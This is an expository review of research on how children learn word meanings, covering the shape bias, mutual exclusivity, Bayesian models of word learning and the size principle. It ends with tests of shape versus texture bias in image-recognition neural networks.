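Shape is a poor guide to broad categories such as "vegetable". Imai, Gentner and Uchida (1994) gave children a new name for a familiar object, such as a carrot, and asked them to find another one among a nail, a rabbit and a potato. Three- and five-year-olds chose the item with the same shape, here the nail, on 62% of trials. Even adults did so a third of the time. If children really believed that one noun covers both carrots and nails, the shape bias would be seriously misleading them.

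Cimpian and Markman doubt that the children believed their own answers. The children had to pick something, and many preschoolers can't yet see for themselves that carrots and potatoes belong together. The pictures were simple line drawings with no background, which made the shapes stand out. In a similar experiment by Chouinard (1999), 43% of the participants would not choose any of the objects, and many children searched the room for a better one.

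Across six experiments, Cimpian and Markman found that the preference for shape disappeared when the objects were more complex, when the pictures showed them in a natural setting, or when children could decline to choose. Children preferred an object of a different shape if it belonged to the same everyday category as the first. This is a strong objection to the claim that preschoolers think nouns simply mean shapes. It matters less for Landau and colleagues' test, which uses new objects, so children have no knowledge of the objects' category to weigh against shape.

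*It's taking shape* reports that three-year-olds also showed a weaker shape bias with unfamiliar objects when those objects had two other features in common. Older children learn that appearance doesn't determine what something is. In Keil (1989), ten-year-olds were certain that an antelope with a surgically lengthened neck had not become a giraffe, even if nobody could tell the difference.

The best-known naming mistakes happen outside the laboratory, when a child uses a word too broadly, for example by calling the moon "ball". This is called *overextension*, and shape seems to play a part in it. In *They call it like they see it* (2005), researchers showed 21 children of around two a set of unfamiliar objects without naming them and recorded what the children said. Adult judges found that the children's names for the objects were based on shape.

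A child who doesn't know the word "moon" may call the moon "ball" because that is the closest word they have, not because they think the moon is a ball. An adult might likewise call an unfamiliar tool "that hammer thing". The children in the experiment had no correct name to use, so their choices are better evidence of how they found a word than of what they thought it meant. To find out whether a child's meaning for "ball" is too broad, a researcher has to ask for a ball and see whether the child also accepts the moon.

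Some errors fit either explanation of the shape bias. Gelman and colleagues (1998) studied why children extend "apple" to a pomegranate, and considered shape, relatedness and the words a child already knows. A pomegranate is round like an apple and is also a fruit, so a child who goes by shape and a child who looks for the right kind of thing could both make this mistake.

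## Why do children give a new word to the object that has no name yet?

The words a child already knows can also help with a new one. When a child who knows the word "ball" but not "whisk" sees both objects and an adult asks for "the dax", the child picks the whisk. This is called the mutual exclusivity effect. The child may soon forget the new word, however.

The name "mutual exclusivity" comes from Markman and Wachtel (1988), who found the effect in preschoolers. They also tested children with a single object whose name the children already knew. According to Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026), in *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity in children's novel word learning*, three-year-olds resisted taking the new word as a second name for the object and instead took it to mean a part or an attribute, such as what the object was made of. Grassmann (2009) lists another study with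 this result and one that disagrees, by Saylor, Sabbagh and Baldwin (2002).

In the condition with one object, the child knows what the adult is referring to and only has to work out what the word means. In the earlier example, the large red wooden ball called "dax" left four candidate meanings for a learner who considered only single features. If the learner already has a word for round things and doesn't want a second one, only "large", "red" and "wooden" remain. A learner who considered only shape would have nothing left, so this preference can conflict with the shape bias. Avoiding second names could also help children learn words for properties, since a child who knows "ball" and hears "turquoise" for a turquoise ball has a reason to consider its colour.

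Markman and Wachtel used the term "mutual exclusivity" for their explanation that children at first assume each object has only one name. Other researchers then used the term for the task and the result as well. Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020), in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, point out that this broader use is awkward for anyone who accepts the result but rejects the explanation. They use "effect" for the result alone, whatever causes it.

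### When the effect appears

Lewis and colleagues combined 146 effect sizes from 48 papers and found a large average effect, d = 1.27 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.55). The project's dataset page, *Mutual exclusivity*, lists 2,505 participants. If children's scores follow a bell curve, about 90% of children choose the new object more often than chance, compared with the 71% who favour shape in the other meta-analysis.

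The effect grows steeply with age, which an average over all ages hides. For typically developing children in the usual task, the fitted effect size is zero at about 15 months, roughly 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three. Researchers often use different methods for different ages, which may exaggerate the rise, but the effect also grew with age in experiments that tested several ages with one method.

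In *The development of a word-learning strategy* (Halberda, 2003), infants saw a car on one screen and a phototube, an electronic component, on another. After three seconds of silence, a recorded voice said something like "Look at that dax", and Halberda measured whether the infants then looked at either object more than before.

The 17-month-olds looked more at the phototube, as the effect predicts. The 16-month-olds showed no reliable change. The 14-month-olds looked more at the car, even though they looked at the correct object when they heard "car", "cup" or "ball". Eleven other infants of about 14 months heard "Look at that" instead of a name and showed no such shift, so the word "dax" made the younger infants look at the car.

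Halberda suggests that the 14-month-olds were trying to rule out the car and got stuck. An infant who simply matched new words with new objects, but wasn't yet good at it, should look back and forth between the two objects. This explanation is ingenious, but it rests on a result from 11 infants and one pair of objects. Halberda also mentions a simpler possibility, that at this age any name draws attention to an object whose name the infant knows. If so, the infants should look at the car even when they hear "ball".

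Children's tendency to give a new word to the unnamed object seems to come too late to help with their first words. Infants understand some very common words by about six months, and they can't rule out an object as already named until they have learned its name.

### Why it grows

Older children know more words and know them better. Lewis and colleagues tested whether this vocabulary knowledge is related to how often children give a new word to the unnamed object. In their tablet study of 154 two- and three-year-olds, children choosing between a new object and a familiar one chose the new one 84% of the time. On other trials, both objects were new but the tablet had just named one, and children chose the unnamed one 77% of the time. Children who did better on a 20-word vocabulary test also did better on both kinds of trial. Once the researchers took vocabulary into account, age made no reliable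 difference.

That is only a correlation, so in another experiment the researchers varied how well children knew the first name. They showed 110 children aged two to four a new object, named it once, twice or three times, and then asked for something with a different new name. More naming made the children more likely to choose the other object. According to the fitted model, a child of average age chose it a little less than half the time after one naming and about two-thirds of the time after three.

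The same pattern holds for words that children learned at home. In *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects*, Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello (2015) tested 66 German-speaking children with familiar objects ranging from shoes to corkscrews. They then checked whether each child could say each object's usual name or only understand it. The table shows the share of trials on which children chose the new object.

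| Knowledge of the familiar object's name | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child only understood it | 51% | 50% | 41% |
| Child said it when asked | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| Child said it spontaneously | 80% | 79% | 94% |

Even four-year-olds did no better than chance when they understood the familiar object's name but couldn't say it, while two-year-olds who knew the name well did much better. Much of the effect's apparent growth with age may therefore come from children knowing the familiar names better rather than using them differently.

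A larger vocabulary can't fully explain why the effect grows with age. The effect also grows when both objects are new and the researcher has just taught a name for one of them. Knowing more words doesn't directly help with either object, so something more general must also improve. Children may become faster at processing words, or they may learn from the words they know that things usually have one name.

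### Rival explanations

Markman proposes that children begin with a built-in preference for one name per object. Good evidence can overcome this preference, and it might come from a more general tendency to prefer one-to-one pairings. On this view, the child takes "dax" to mean the whisk because the ball already has a name.

Other researchers think that children may simply match a new word with the newest object, without needing to reject the ball. A related proposal is that children start looking for names for things that lack one once they have learned enough words. Mather (2013), in *Bootstrapping the early lexicon*, points out that the standard task can't separate these ideas from Markman's, because the object without a name is almost always the less familiar one too.

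In Eve Clark's explanation, a child may assume that speakers use the usual word for a thing and mean something else when they use a different word. The child can then reason that an adult who wanted the ball would have said "ball".

Children might also learn the preference from language. After learning many words, a child could notice that most things have one name each and expect the next word to follow the pattern. That expectation would be an overhypothesis, like the one about shape that Smith and colleagues taught toddlers.

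Halberda's account, in which children reason by elimination, is compatible with several of these explanations. The child reasons that "dax" means either the car or the phototube, and that it doesn't mean the car, so it must mean the phototube. The child could reject the car because of a rule about names or a belief about the speaker. Evidence of elimination counts mainly against the idea that children go straight to the new object without first ruling out the car.

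The explanations make different predictions about bilingual children, autistic children, and tasks where the child hears a new fact about an object instead of a new name.

| Explanation | Bilingual children | Autistic children | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in preference for one name | Show the effect, unless experience overrides it | Show the effect | No effect, if the preference concerns only names |
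| Attraction to novel things | Show the effect | Show the effect | Effect when one object is newer |
| Reasoning about the speaker | Show the effect if the speaker would know the usual word | Weaker effect, if they find such reasoning harder | Effect |
| Learned regularity about names | Weaker effect, unless they track each language separately | Show the effect once they know enough words | No effect |

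### Is it just novelty?

Novelty plays some part. Mather describes experiments in which toddlers chose the most novel object even when other unnamed objects were present. Merriman and Bowman (1989) found that two-year-olds sometimes preferred the more novel object even when it belonged to a category they could name. Ten-month-olds are sensitive to new objects and new labels, well before infants reliably choose by exclusion.

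But novelty alone doesn't fit Grassmann and colleagues' results. A two-year-old who understands "brush" but can't say it has probably seen plenty of brushes, so a child attracted to novelty should still choose the new object. Yet two-year-olds chose it only about half the time when they couldn't say the familiar object's name. *One Function One Tool?*, a review that compares word learning with tool use, describes another test in which children handled both objects first, to make them equally noticeable. Children still tended to choose the new object, though handling may not have made the two equally familiar. According to Mather, Halberda (2006) found that preschoolers and adults often check the familiar object after hearing a new word, even if they are already looking at the new one. They wouldn't need to check if they went only by novelty.

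### Bilingual children

A child who grows up with German and English learns that a car is both "Auto" and "car". If children learn from the words they hear to expect one name per thing, bilingual children should be less likely to give a new word to the object that has no name yet. Early results fit this prediction. Houston-Price and colleagues (2010), for example, found no such tendency in bilingual infants at an age when monolingual infants showed it.

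In Lewis and colleagues' meta-analysis, the 12 results from children learning two or three languages averaged d = 0.57. The confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 1.28, so the true average could be zero or nearly as large as the 1.37 for monolingual children in the standard task. After adjusting for age, the effect was 0.61 larger in monolingual children (p = 0.06), which is weak evidence for a difference.

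That analysis covered work published up to 2017, and several later studies found no difference. In *When Language Background Does Not Matter*, Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne (2025) tested 37 monolingual and 37 bilingual three-year-olds at home over video. A cartoon bear used a new word while a car and an unfamiliar object were on tables in front of it. Both groups chose the unfamiliar object well above chance and still remembered the word five minutes later, with no reliable difference between them. The bilingual children did this despite having smaller German vocabularies, probably because nearly all German-speaking children know the word for "car" by that age. Bilingual children in earlier studies may have done worse because they knew the names of the familiar objects less well.

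Bleijlevens and colleagues argue that only reasoning about the speaker explains their result without extra assumptions, since the bear spoke German and would have used the German word for the car. But the result also fits the idea that children expect one name per object within each language. Au and Glusman (1990) found that monolingual and bilingual people apply this expectation within a language but not across languages. Each child made only one choice in this task, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, especially in memory. Still, the result counts against the idea that hearing two names for everything stops children from using exclusion.

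### Autistic children and new facts

Researchers have tested the speaker-based explanation with autistic children because they expect these children to find it harder to work out what other people intend. If autistic children still choose the unnamed object, reasoning about the speaker's intentions may not be necessary. Lewis and colleagues grouped autistic children with late talkers, deaf children, children with Down syndrome and children with language impairments, because there were few studies of each. Only four of the 15 results for this combined group came from autistic children.

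The group as a whole showed a strong effect (d = 1.46), but many of these children were older than the typically developing participants. Compared with typically developing children of the same age, their effect was 0.80 smaller. The results suggest that children can choose by exclusion despite a range of difficulties. They can't show how much autistic children in particular rely on reasoning about the speaker, or whether these children reach the same choice in another way.

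Researchers can test whether the preference is only about names by using facts instead. Suppose an adult says of one unfamiliar object, "My uncle gave me this," and then asks for "the one my dog likes". A child who only assumes that each object has one name has no reason to choose the other object, since the dog could like the uncle's gift. But a child who thinks about the speaker might expect the adult to mention the uncle again if they wanted the same object, and so choose the other one.

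Grassmann and colleagues note that researchers have found the effect with facts, proper names, verbs and adjectives. This is hard to explain if the preference concerns only the names of objects. But Lewis and colleagues left facts out of their meta-analysis, so it doesn't show whether the effect is as strong for facts as for words. Children might also avoid the first object for different reasons when they hear a fact than when they hear a word.

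### Does it matter who is speaking?

If children reason about the speaker, what the speaker knows should affect which object they choose. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay cite two experiments that support this. Diesendruck (2005) found that children were less likely to exclude the familiar object when the speaker probably didn't know its usual name. Diesendruck and colleagues (2010) found something similar with speakers who had used words wrongly. Neither a simple attraction to novelty nor a rule about names that ignores who is talking can explain these results.

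Banerjee and Gangopadhyay's own experiment gives less support. In it, 24 children aged four to seven watched videos of two women, one of whom named familiar objects correctly while the other named them wrongly. Each woman then taught new words while a new object and a familiar one appeared on the screen, and the object she was naming bounced. The bouncing object was always the new one in one session and always the familiar one in the other.

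When the new object bounced, children later matched the word to it 61% of the time if the accurate speaker had taught the word and 71% if the inaccurate speaker had. Chance was 50%, and the difference between the speakers was not reliable. When the familiar object bounced, children performed at chance on both the familiar objects and the new ones.

None of the explanations predicts this pattern well. Children who insisted on one name per object should have given the word to the new object even when the familiar one bounced, and children who trusted the accurate speaker should have accepted her word as a second name. In an earlier experiment by Krogh-Jespersen and Echols (2012), two-year-olds did accept second names more readily from an accurate speaker. The bouncing may have been too weak a sign of what the women meant, and 24 children are too few to rule out a modest effect of the speaker's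 accuracy.

In the session where the new object bounced, the two women used different new words for the same object, yet children performed above chance on both words. Apparently, they could accept a second name when neither name was already well established.

The evidence fits a mix of causes better than any single one. Infants may choose the new object because it is novel, before they know many names, and knowing a familiar object's name well clearly makes it easier to rule that object out. By preschool age, children also seem to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant the familiar object. It is unclear whether children also need a separate, built-in assumption about names.

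### When one thing has several names

A strict rule of one name per object would often mislead children. A sofa is also a couch, and every dog is also an animal. Suppose a child who knows "dog" but not "animal" sees a dog beside a strange machine. If somebody says "Look at the animal," a child following the rule will exclude the dog and choose the machine, whereas a guess might have been correct.

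Adults can prevent this mistake by explaining how two names are related. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay note that children relax the preference when a speaker says something like "a poodle is a type of dog". In an experiment reported in *Flexible use of mutual exclusivity* (Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan, 2016), children who heard the speakers only in audio recordings failed to accept overlapping names. Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that children gradually learn to use information from the conversation to decide when to accept a second name.

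A child learning two languages also has to work out which language a new word belongs to. Knowing the English name for a car shouldn't prevent the child from learning the German one, but once the child knows the German name, another German word is more likely to mean something else. The surrounding sentence can help. Rochanavibhata and colleagues (cited by Bleijlevens and colleagues) found a weaker effect when children heard a new word by itself than when they heard it in a sentence that showed its language.

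## How should a rational learner choose among the remaining meanings?

If an adult points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", a child who expects the word to name a kind of thing still can't tell whether it means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Hearing the word used for more Dalmatians won't rule out any of these meanings, because every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. But someone who heard it used for three Dalmatians and nothing else would probably suspect that it means "Dalmatian".

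Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explain this suspicion with probabilities in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. In their model, the learner tracks how likely each candidate meaning is and updates these probabilities with every example, rather than only ruling meanings in or out.

### Weighing the candidates

The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Each candidate meaning h has a *prior* probability p(h), which is how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. The *likelihood* p(X | h) is the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the right meaning. Multiplying the two gives each candidate a score, and dividing by the total of all the scores gives the *posterior*, the candidate's probability after the examples:

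p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

To calculate the likelihood, Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are random draws from the things the word covers. If a word covers K things, each has a 1/K chance of being drawn, so the likelihood of n examples is (1/K)^n. If a candidate meaning does not cover one of the examples, its likelihood is zero. This gives the *size principle*: the smallest concept that contains all the examples has the highest likelihood, and its advantage over larger concepts grows with each further example.

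Suppose a child's world contains 20 animals, including 8 dogs, 2 of which are Dalmatians. If "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are equally plausible meanings at the start, one labeled Dalmatian gives them scores in the ratio 1/2 : 1/8 : 1/20. Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07.

Most people would guess "dog" here, because adults usually call a Dalmatian a dog. We can build this into the priors by giving "dog" 0.8 and the other two meanings 0.1 each. After the same example, "dog" is then the most probable meaning, at 0.65.

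To decide whether a poodle is also a fep, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the meanings that cover poodles, here "dog" and "animal". This method, called *hypothesis averaging*, lets the learner act on several possible meanings without settling on one.

| Priors | Examples of "fep" | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" | Chance that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One Dalmatian | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
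| Equal | Three Dalmatians | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Favouring "dog" | One Dalmatian | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Favouring "dog" | Three Dalmatians | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Favouring "dog" | A Dalmatian, a terrier and a Labrador | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

A learner with only one example depends mainly on already having the right prior. A single Dalmatian favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by only 4 to 1, which isn't enough to overcome a prior that favours "dog" by 8 to 1. Three Dalmatians favour "Dalmatian" by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, so both learners in the table end up preferring the same meaning. The size principle thus explains how two or three examples can settle a meaning.

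The size principle can't replace those expectations either. In the toy world of round, red, large and wooden things, the learner had no preference among the 32,768 concepts that fit one labelled ball. If it starts using the size principle, it gives a 47% chance that the word covers a ball of another colour and the same chance that it covers a small blue plastic cube. The most probable concept covers only the kind of object already labelled. Xu and Tenenbaum likewise argue that a learner can generalise only if its prior puts most of the probability on relatively few concepts.

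### What people do with one example and with three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the model with a puppet called Mr Frog, who speaks his own language. They showed 22 adults one or three photographs labelled with a new word, then asked them which of 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles showed other things the word named. In a later experiment, 36 three- and four-year-olds saw toys instead. A researcher held up ten toys in turn and asked about each, "Is this a fep?"

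The table shows how often people extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The column headings use dogs as an example. "Three examples" means three of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians.

| Who, and what they saw | Same breed | Other dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three examples | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example | 96% | 40% | 17% |
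| Children, three examples | 94% | 6% | 0% |

As the model predicts, both groups became much more cautious about extending the word after three similar examples. They also gave the word a broader meaning when the examples were more varied. For instance, after examples of three different kinds of animal, children extended the word to other animals 62% of the time.

Children who saw only one toy heard its name three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. The difference must therefore come from how many objects had the name. This is hard to explain if learning simply strengthens a link between a word and a set of features, because all three Dalmatians have the features of dogs as well as those of Dalmatians.

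Xu and Tenenbaum's full model had more than three candidate meanings. They asked adults to rate how similar pairs of the objects were, used the ratings to sort the objects into nested groups, and treated almost every group as a possible meaning. They gave more distinctive groups higher priors. To match the adults closely, they also had to multiply the priors of everyday, or *basic-level*, categories, such as "dog", by ten. This raised the correlation with the adults' choices from 0.89 to 0.99. It didn't help with the children, for whom the correlation was 0.91 without the boost and 0.89 with it.

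Adults' strong preference for basic-level meanings may therefore come from long experience with words. That fits the earlier finding that preschoolers favoured this level only when they could translate the new word into a familiar one.

The close match doesn't show that people average over meanings in their heads. A group average of 76% could come from people who are each uncertain, or from a group where about three-quarters choose "dog" and the rest choose "Dalmatian". Xu and Tenenbaum present the model as an account of what learners achieve and don't claim that it describes their mental steps.

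A learner can also use the same principle to choose between meanings when neither contains the other, such as a shape and a material. In experiments by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell (2002), which Xu and Tenenbaum discuss, people who saw one solid thing with an irregular shape and an unfamiliar material preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several nearly identical ones, they switched to "a blicket", as if it named the shape. If the word named only a material, it would be odd for every piece to have the same irregular shape.

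### Is the coincidence really what people notice?

Larissa Samuelson and Linda Smith, who both explain much of word learning through attention and memory, were among the model's critics. With two colleagues, they pointed out that Xu and Tenenbaum's participants saw all three examples together. People who see three Dalmatians side by side tend to compare them and notice their spots, and this alone could make them choose only Dalmatians.

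*Learning Words in Space and Time* (Spencer and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea on 58 adults. When the three examples appeared together, people chose 11% of the other dogs (again averaged over the three domains), compared with 48% after a single example. When the examples appeared one after another for a second each, the result reversed, and people chose 53% after three examples and 31% after one. Six examples in sequence should have made the coincidence far more suspicious than three, but people still chose 52%.

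In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) suspected a different cause, the order of the trials. When Spencer and colleagues showed examples in sequence, everyone had seen sets of three Dalmatians before seeing one alone. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 adults each, varying the order of the trials, the timing of the examples and some smaller details. When trials with one example came first, people narrowed the meaning strongly after three examples, whether the examples appeared together (d between 1.10 and 1.27) or in sequence (d between 1.24 and 1.43). When trials with three examples came first, the effect disappeared or reversed.

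Their explanation is that people who have just seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth, so they interpret it narrowly too. This is plausible, but giving the single Dalmatian a different name from the earlier three should then have prevented the narrow interpretation, and it made no difference. Lewis and Frank suggest that people may not have paid attention to the names.

Trial order also can't explain why people who had seen three or six Dalmatians in sequence then chose half of the other dogs. Those were the first trials in Spencer and colleagues' experiments, so no earlier trial could have influenced people's choices.

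Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data using only the first part of each experiment. This is a cleaner comparison because in the second part people interpreted words narrowly whatever they saw. In the first part, people chose fewer other dogs after three examples than after one, and they chose more when the examples appeared in sequence.

So the coincidence effect still holds, but Xu and Tenenbaum's formula has no term for timing. People who forget earlier examples might behave as if they had seen fewer. That would explain a weaker effect, but not why six examples had no more effect than three. Caplan proposes that learners instead build one meaning from the features they notice and revise it only when a new example doesn't fit well enough. Features that several examples share stand out more when the examples are in view together, so the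 learner builds a narrower meaning.

This resembles the "propose but verify" account, in which the learner keeps one guess until something contradicts it. Someone who first takes "fep" to mean "dog" will never meet a Dalmatian that contradicts the guess. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell found this pattern in adults who met the examples in separate situations. The adults kept to a basic-level meaning, such as "dog", even after five examples of the narrower kind.

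*Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences* (Wang and Trueswell, 2019) then tested 32 children aged three to five. These children also strongly preferred to interpret a new word as "dog", even when they had heard it used only for Dalmatians. They chose the narrower meaning when they were also learning a contrasting word at the same level. In a second experiment with 20 children, some chose the narrower meaning after hearing "It's a kind of dog." Children usually encounter examples of a word at different times, so the size principle may help them less at home than when they see three toys together.

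In *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment with 41 children and asked parents which of the toys' categories each child knew. In the model, a child can settle on "Labrador" only if that category is among the candidates, so children who know more categories should narrow the word's meaning more.

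They found a smaller effect overall, and it came entirely from the children who knew fewer categories. These children extended the word to other members of the basic-level category 26% of the time after one example, and never after three. Children who knew more categories showed no difference. The researchers then showed 23 new children the three examples with ribbons on two of them, so that the children wouldn't mistake them for the same toy. Those who knew fewer categories again became more cautious, extending the word 6% of the time after three examples. Those who knew more categories extended it more often, rising from 25% after one example to 35% after three.

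These groups were small, but the pattern appeared twice and is the opposite of what the model predicts. Since adults do narrow a word's meaning, Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the ability dips and then returns, and that children's knowledge of word forms might explain this. For example, a child who has noticed that English names for narrow kinds are often compounds, such as "sheepdog", has some reason to think that a short word like "fep" means something broader. Such knowledge would change the child's prior, so this explanation would fit a Bayesian account in general but not Xu and Tenenbaum's particular model.

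### Learning what to expect

A Bayesian model can explain almost any behaviour if the modeller is free to choose the prior. Jenkins and colleagues point out that fifteen toys can form over 30,000 different sets, but Xu and Tenenbaum's model includes only 12 of them. Where a child would get such a short list matters a great deal.

Some of it could come from words the child has already learned. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, borrow an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag. After drawing a single blue marble from a new bag, they would expect the rest to be blue. The belief that each bag contains only one colour is an overhypothesis, like the earlier one about names and shapes.

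Their model learns at two levels at once. At the lower level, it learns what the members of each category are like. At the higher level, it estimates how much members of the same category tend to differ in each feature. If things with the same name nearly always share a shape but vary in colour, the model predicts that things with a new name will do the same, before it is given any examples of them.

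A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a child considers just two possibilities: either things with the same name always have the same shape, or names have nothing to do with shape. If there are four equally common shapes, two things would share a shape by chance a quarter of the time. The child starts by giving the shape rule a probability of only 0.1.

Now the child learns a name for two objects that have the same shape. This is four times as likely if the shape rule is true, so the rule's probability rises to 0.31. It rises to 0.64 after a second such name, 0.88 after a third, and 0.97 after a fourth. When the child then hears a fifth name for a single object, the chance that another object with that name will have the same shape is about 0.97, up from 0.33 before the child learned the first name.

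Smith and colleagues taught toddlers four names for pairs of objects in this way, and the toddlers started to extend new names by shape. The calculation shows that four names could be enough evidence to conclude that object names follow shape. It doesn't show whether toddlers reason this way or form a habit of attending to shape.

A learned prior still depends on earlier assumptions. The child in this calculation was already considering shape and thought that names might follow a rule. Kemp and colleagues' model likewise receives objects described by features such as shape and colour. It can learn which features matter for names, but it can't discover a feature missing from the descriptions.

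Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people could learn the preference for basic-level meanings in a similar way. Adults nearly always use the basic-level word, such as "dog", when they name something, even though most named categories are narrower, such as breeds. A child who tracks how people talk therefore has good reason to expect a new word to have a basic-level meaning.

Known words can also change the priors for particular meanings, which is one way to build the mutual exclusivity effect into the model. Suppose the learner who favours "dog" already knows the English word "dog". If the learner cuts the prior that a new word also means "dog" to a tenth of its value, a single Dalmatian example makes "Dalmatian" the most probable meaning, at 0.77. A strict rule of one name per object would go too far by eliminating all three meanings, since each would give the Dalmatian a second name. Eve Clark's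 milder principle, that no two words mean exactly the same thing, removes only "dog" and leaves "Dalmatian" at 0.91.

This may be why it helped that Mr Frog spoke another language, since the English word "dog" then doesn't count against his.

### What the speaker adds

A person usually chooses what to name and wants the child to understand, whereas the learner so far has treated examples as random draws. Children can use the speaker's choice and intention in several ways.

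A learner can try to work out which object the speaker means. In experiments by Dare Baldwin and her colleagues, which Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an adult looked into a bucket and said something like "Look, a fep!" while the child was looking at another object. By 18 months, children followed the adult's gaze and took the word to name the object in the bucket. If they had linked the word to whatever they were looking at when they heard it, they would have learned the wrong meaning.

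Children can also use signs of what the speaker was trying to do. Tomasello and Barton (1994) had an adult announce "Let's glip the doll," perform one action and say "Oops!", then perform another and say "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action. Researchers disagree about whether children think about the adult's intentions or just respond to cues that draw their attention, but in both cases the adult's behaviour helps them work out what the word refers to.

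How far a learner should extend a word also depends on how the examples came about. The size principle relies on the examples being drawn from the things the word covers. If a child hears "dog" only for Dalmatians because the family next door breeds them, the breeding explains the coincidence, so the child shouldn't conclude that "dog" means "Dalmatian".

In a separate study, *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether learners take this into account, using unfamiliar computer-drawn objects. For some participants, a researcher chose three similar objects and called them "feps". For others, the researcher named only one fep and asked them to point to two more, offering children a sticker if both were right. These participants tended to pick similar objects, and the researcher confirmed that they were feps.

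Everyone saw nearly the same examples, but a learner who picked the last two without knowing the word's meaning can't treat them as samples from that meaning. In the Dalmatian example, this learner should still give a poodle a 0.68 chance of being a fep, whereas three examples from a teacher would lower that chance to 0.11. As predicted, both adults and preschoolers extended the word more broadly when they had chosen the examples themselves. Lewis and Frank replicated the study in 2016 but caution that small design details can affect the size of the effect.

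A good teacher chooses examples that are more informative than random ones. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who chooses the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept, and a learner who knows that the teacher is doing this. In one experiment, adults taught each other the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points. Teachers tended to mark opposite corners, and learners who knew that the points came from a teacher could infer that they were corners.

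Suppose "fep" means "dog". If the teacher picks two of the eight dogs at random, allowing repeats, both will be Dalmatians about 6% of the time. Suppose instead that the teacher picks each pair with probability proportional to how strongly it would convince a learner who uses the size principle that "fep" means "dog". Two Dalmatians would lead this learner towards "Dalmatian", so the teacher picks them only about 2% of the time.

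A learner who knows this can draw a stronger conclusion from seeing two Dalmatians. With the priors that favour "dog", the probability of "Dalmatian" is 0.85, compared with 0.66 if the examples were random. This conclusion depends on trusting the teacher, and would be a mistake if the teacher had picked the dogs carelessly. Researchers have applied the same idea to demonstrations for machines.

Speakers can be informative even when they aren't teaching. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman model a speaker who prefers words that narrow down what the listener might think of. In *Inferring word meanings by assuming that speakers are informative* (2014), they use this model to explain how a child could learn a word from one ambiguous sentence.

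Suppose two teddy bears are on a table. One wears a hat and a scarf, and the other wears only a scarf. An adult points to the bear with the hat and says, "This is a bear with a dax." The word could mean "hat" or "scarf", since this bear has both. But a speaker who wanted to tell the bears apart would mention the hat.

In the model, the speaker chooses a description with probability proportional to one divided by the number of things it fits. "Hat" fits one bear and "scarf" fits two, so their scores are 1 and 1/2. If the child found both meanings equally plausible beforehand, "hat" now has probability 2/3 and "scarf" 1/3. If there were two more bears wearing only scarves, "scarf" would fit four bears, and the probability of "hat" would rise to 4/5.

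This is the size principle applied to the scene the speaker is describing instead of to everything the word covers. Frank and Goodman found that adults' judgements closely matched the model's predictions, and that preschoolers could also use this kind of information to work out a word's meaning. *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference* (Choe and Papafragou, 2023) applies similar reasoning to words like "poodle". A speaker who uses a narrower word than "dog" presumably has a reason to be that specific.

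The child needs to know what the speaker is trying to distinguish. If the adult can't see the second bear, or is just admiring the first one's clothes, "dax" is no more likely to mean "hat" than "scarf".

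## Do neural networks extend a new label by shape?

A neural network learns to recognise objects by adjusting many weights until its answers fit a set of labelled pictures. Many ways of sorting new pictures would fit the same training set, so a trained network, like a child, has an inductive bias. Researchers have adapted psychologists' tests of the shape bias to identify this bias in networks. Some reported that networks tend to sort by shape and others that they tend to sort by texture, partly because the tests differed.

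### Three tests

The *matching test* is a version of Landau and colleagues' test that uses pictures. One possible match shares the first object's shape, and the other shares its colour or texture. Most image classifiers can't answer a question about a new name, so the researcher compares the pictures' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the network computes for them. The match whose embedding is more similar to the first object's counts as the network's choice. A network with no preference would choose the shape match 50% of the time. The test shows which feature has more effect on how similar the embeddings are, but only for the objects tested.

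In the *cue-conflict test*, researchers show a network pictures that combine the shape of one familiar thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and record whether it answers "cat" or "elephant". The test measures whether the network relies more on shape or texture to choose between categories it already knows, not how it extends a new label. The score leaves out pictures that the network assigns to neither category.

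The *cue-removal test* uses ordinary pictures. The researcher scrambles the shape, smooths away the texture or removes the colour, and measures how far accuracy falls. This shows which cues the network depends on, but it may follow a different cue when two conflict. A network might need shape to recognise most cats and still label a cat "elephant" when the whole picture has the texture of elephant skin.

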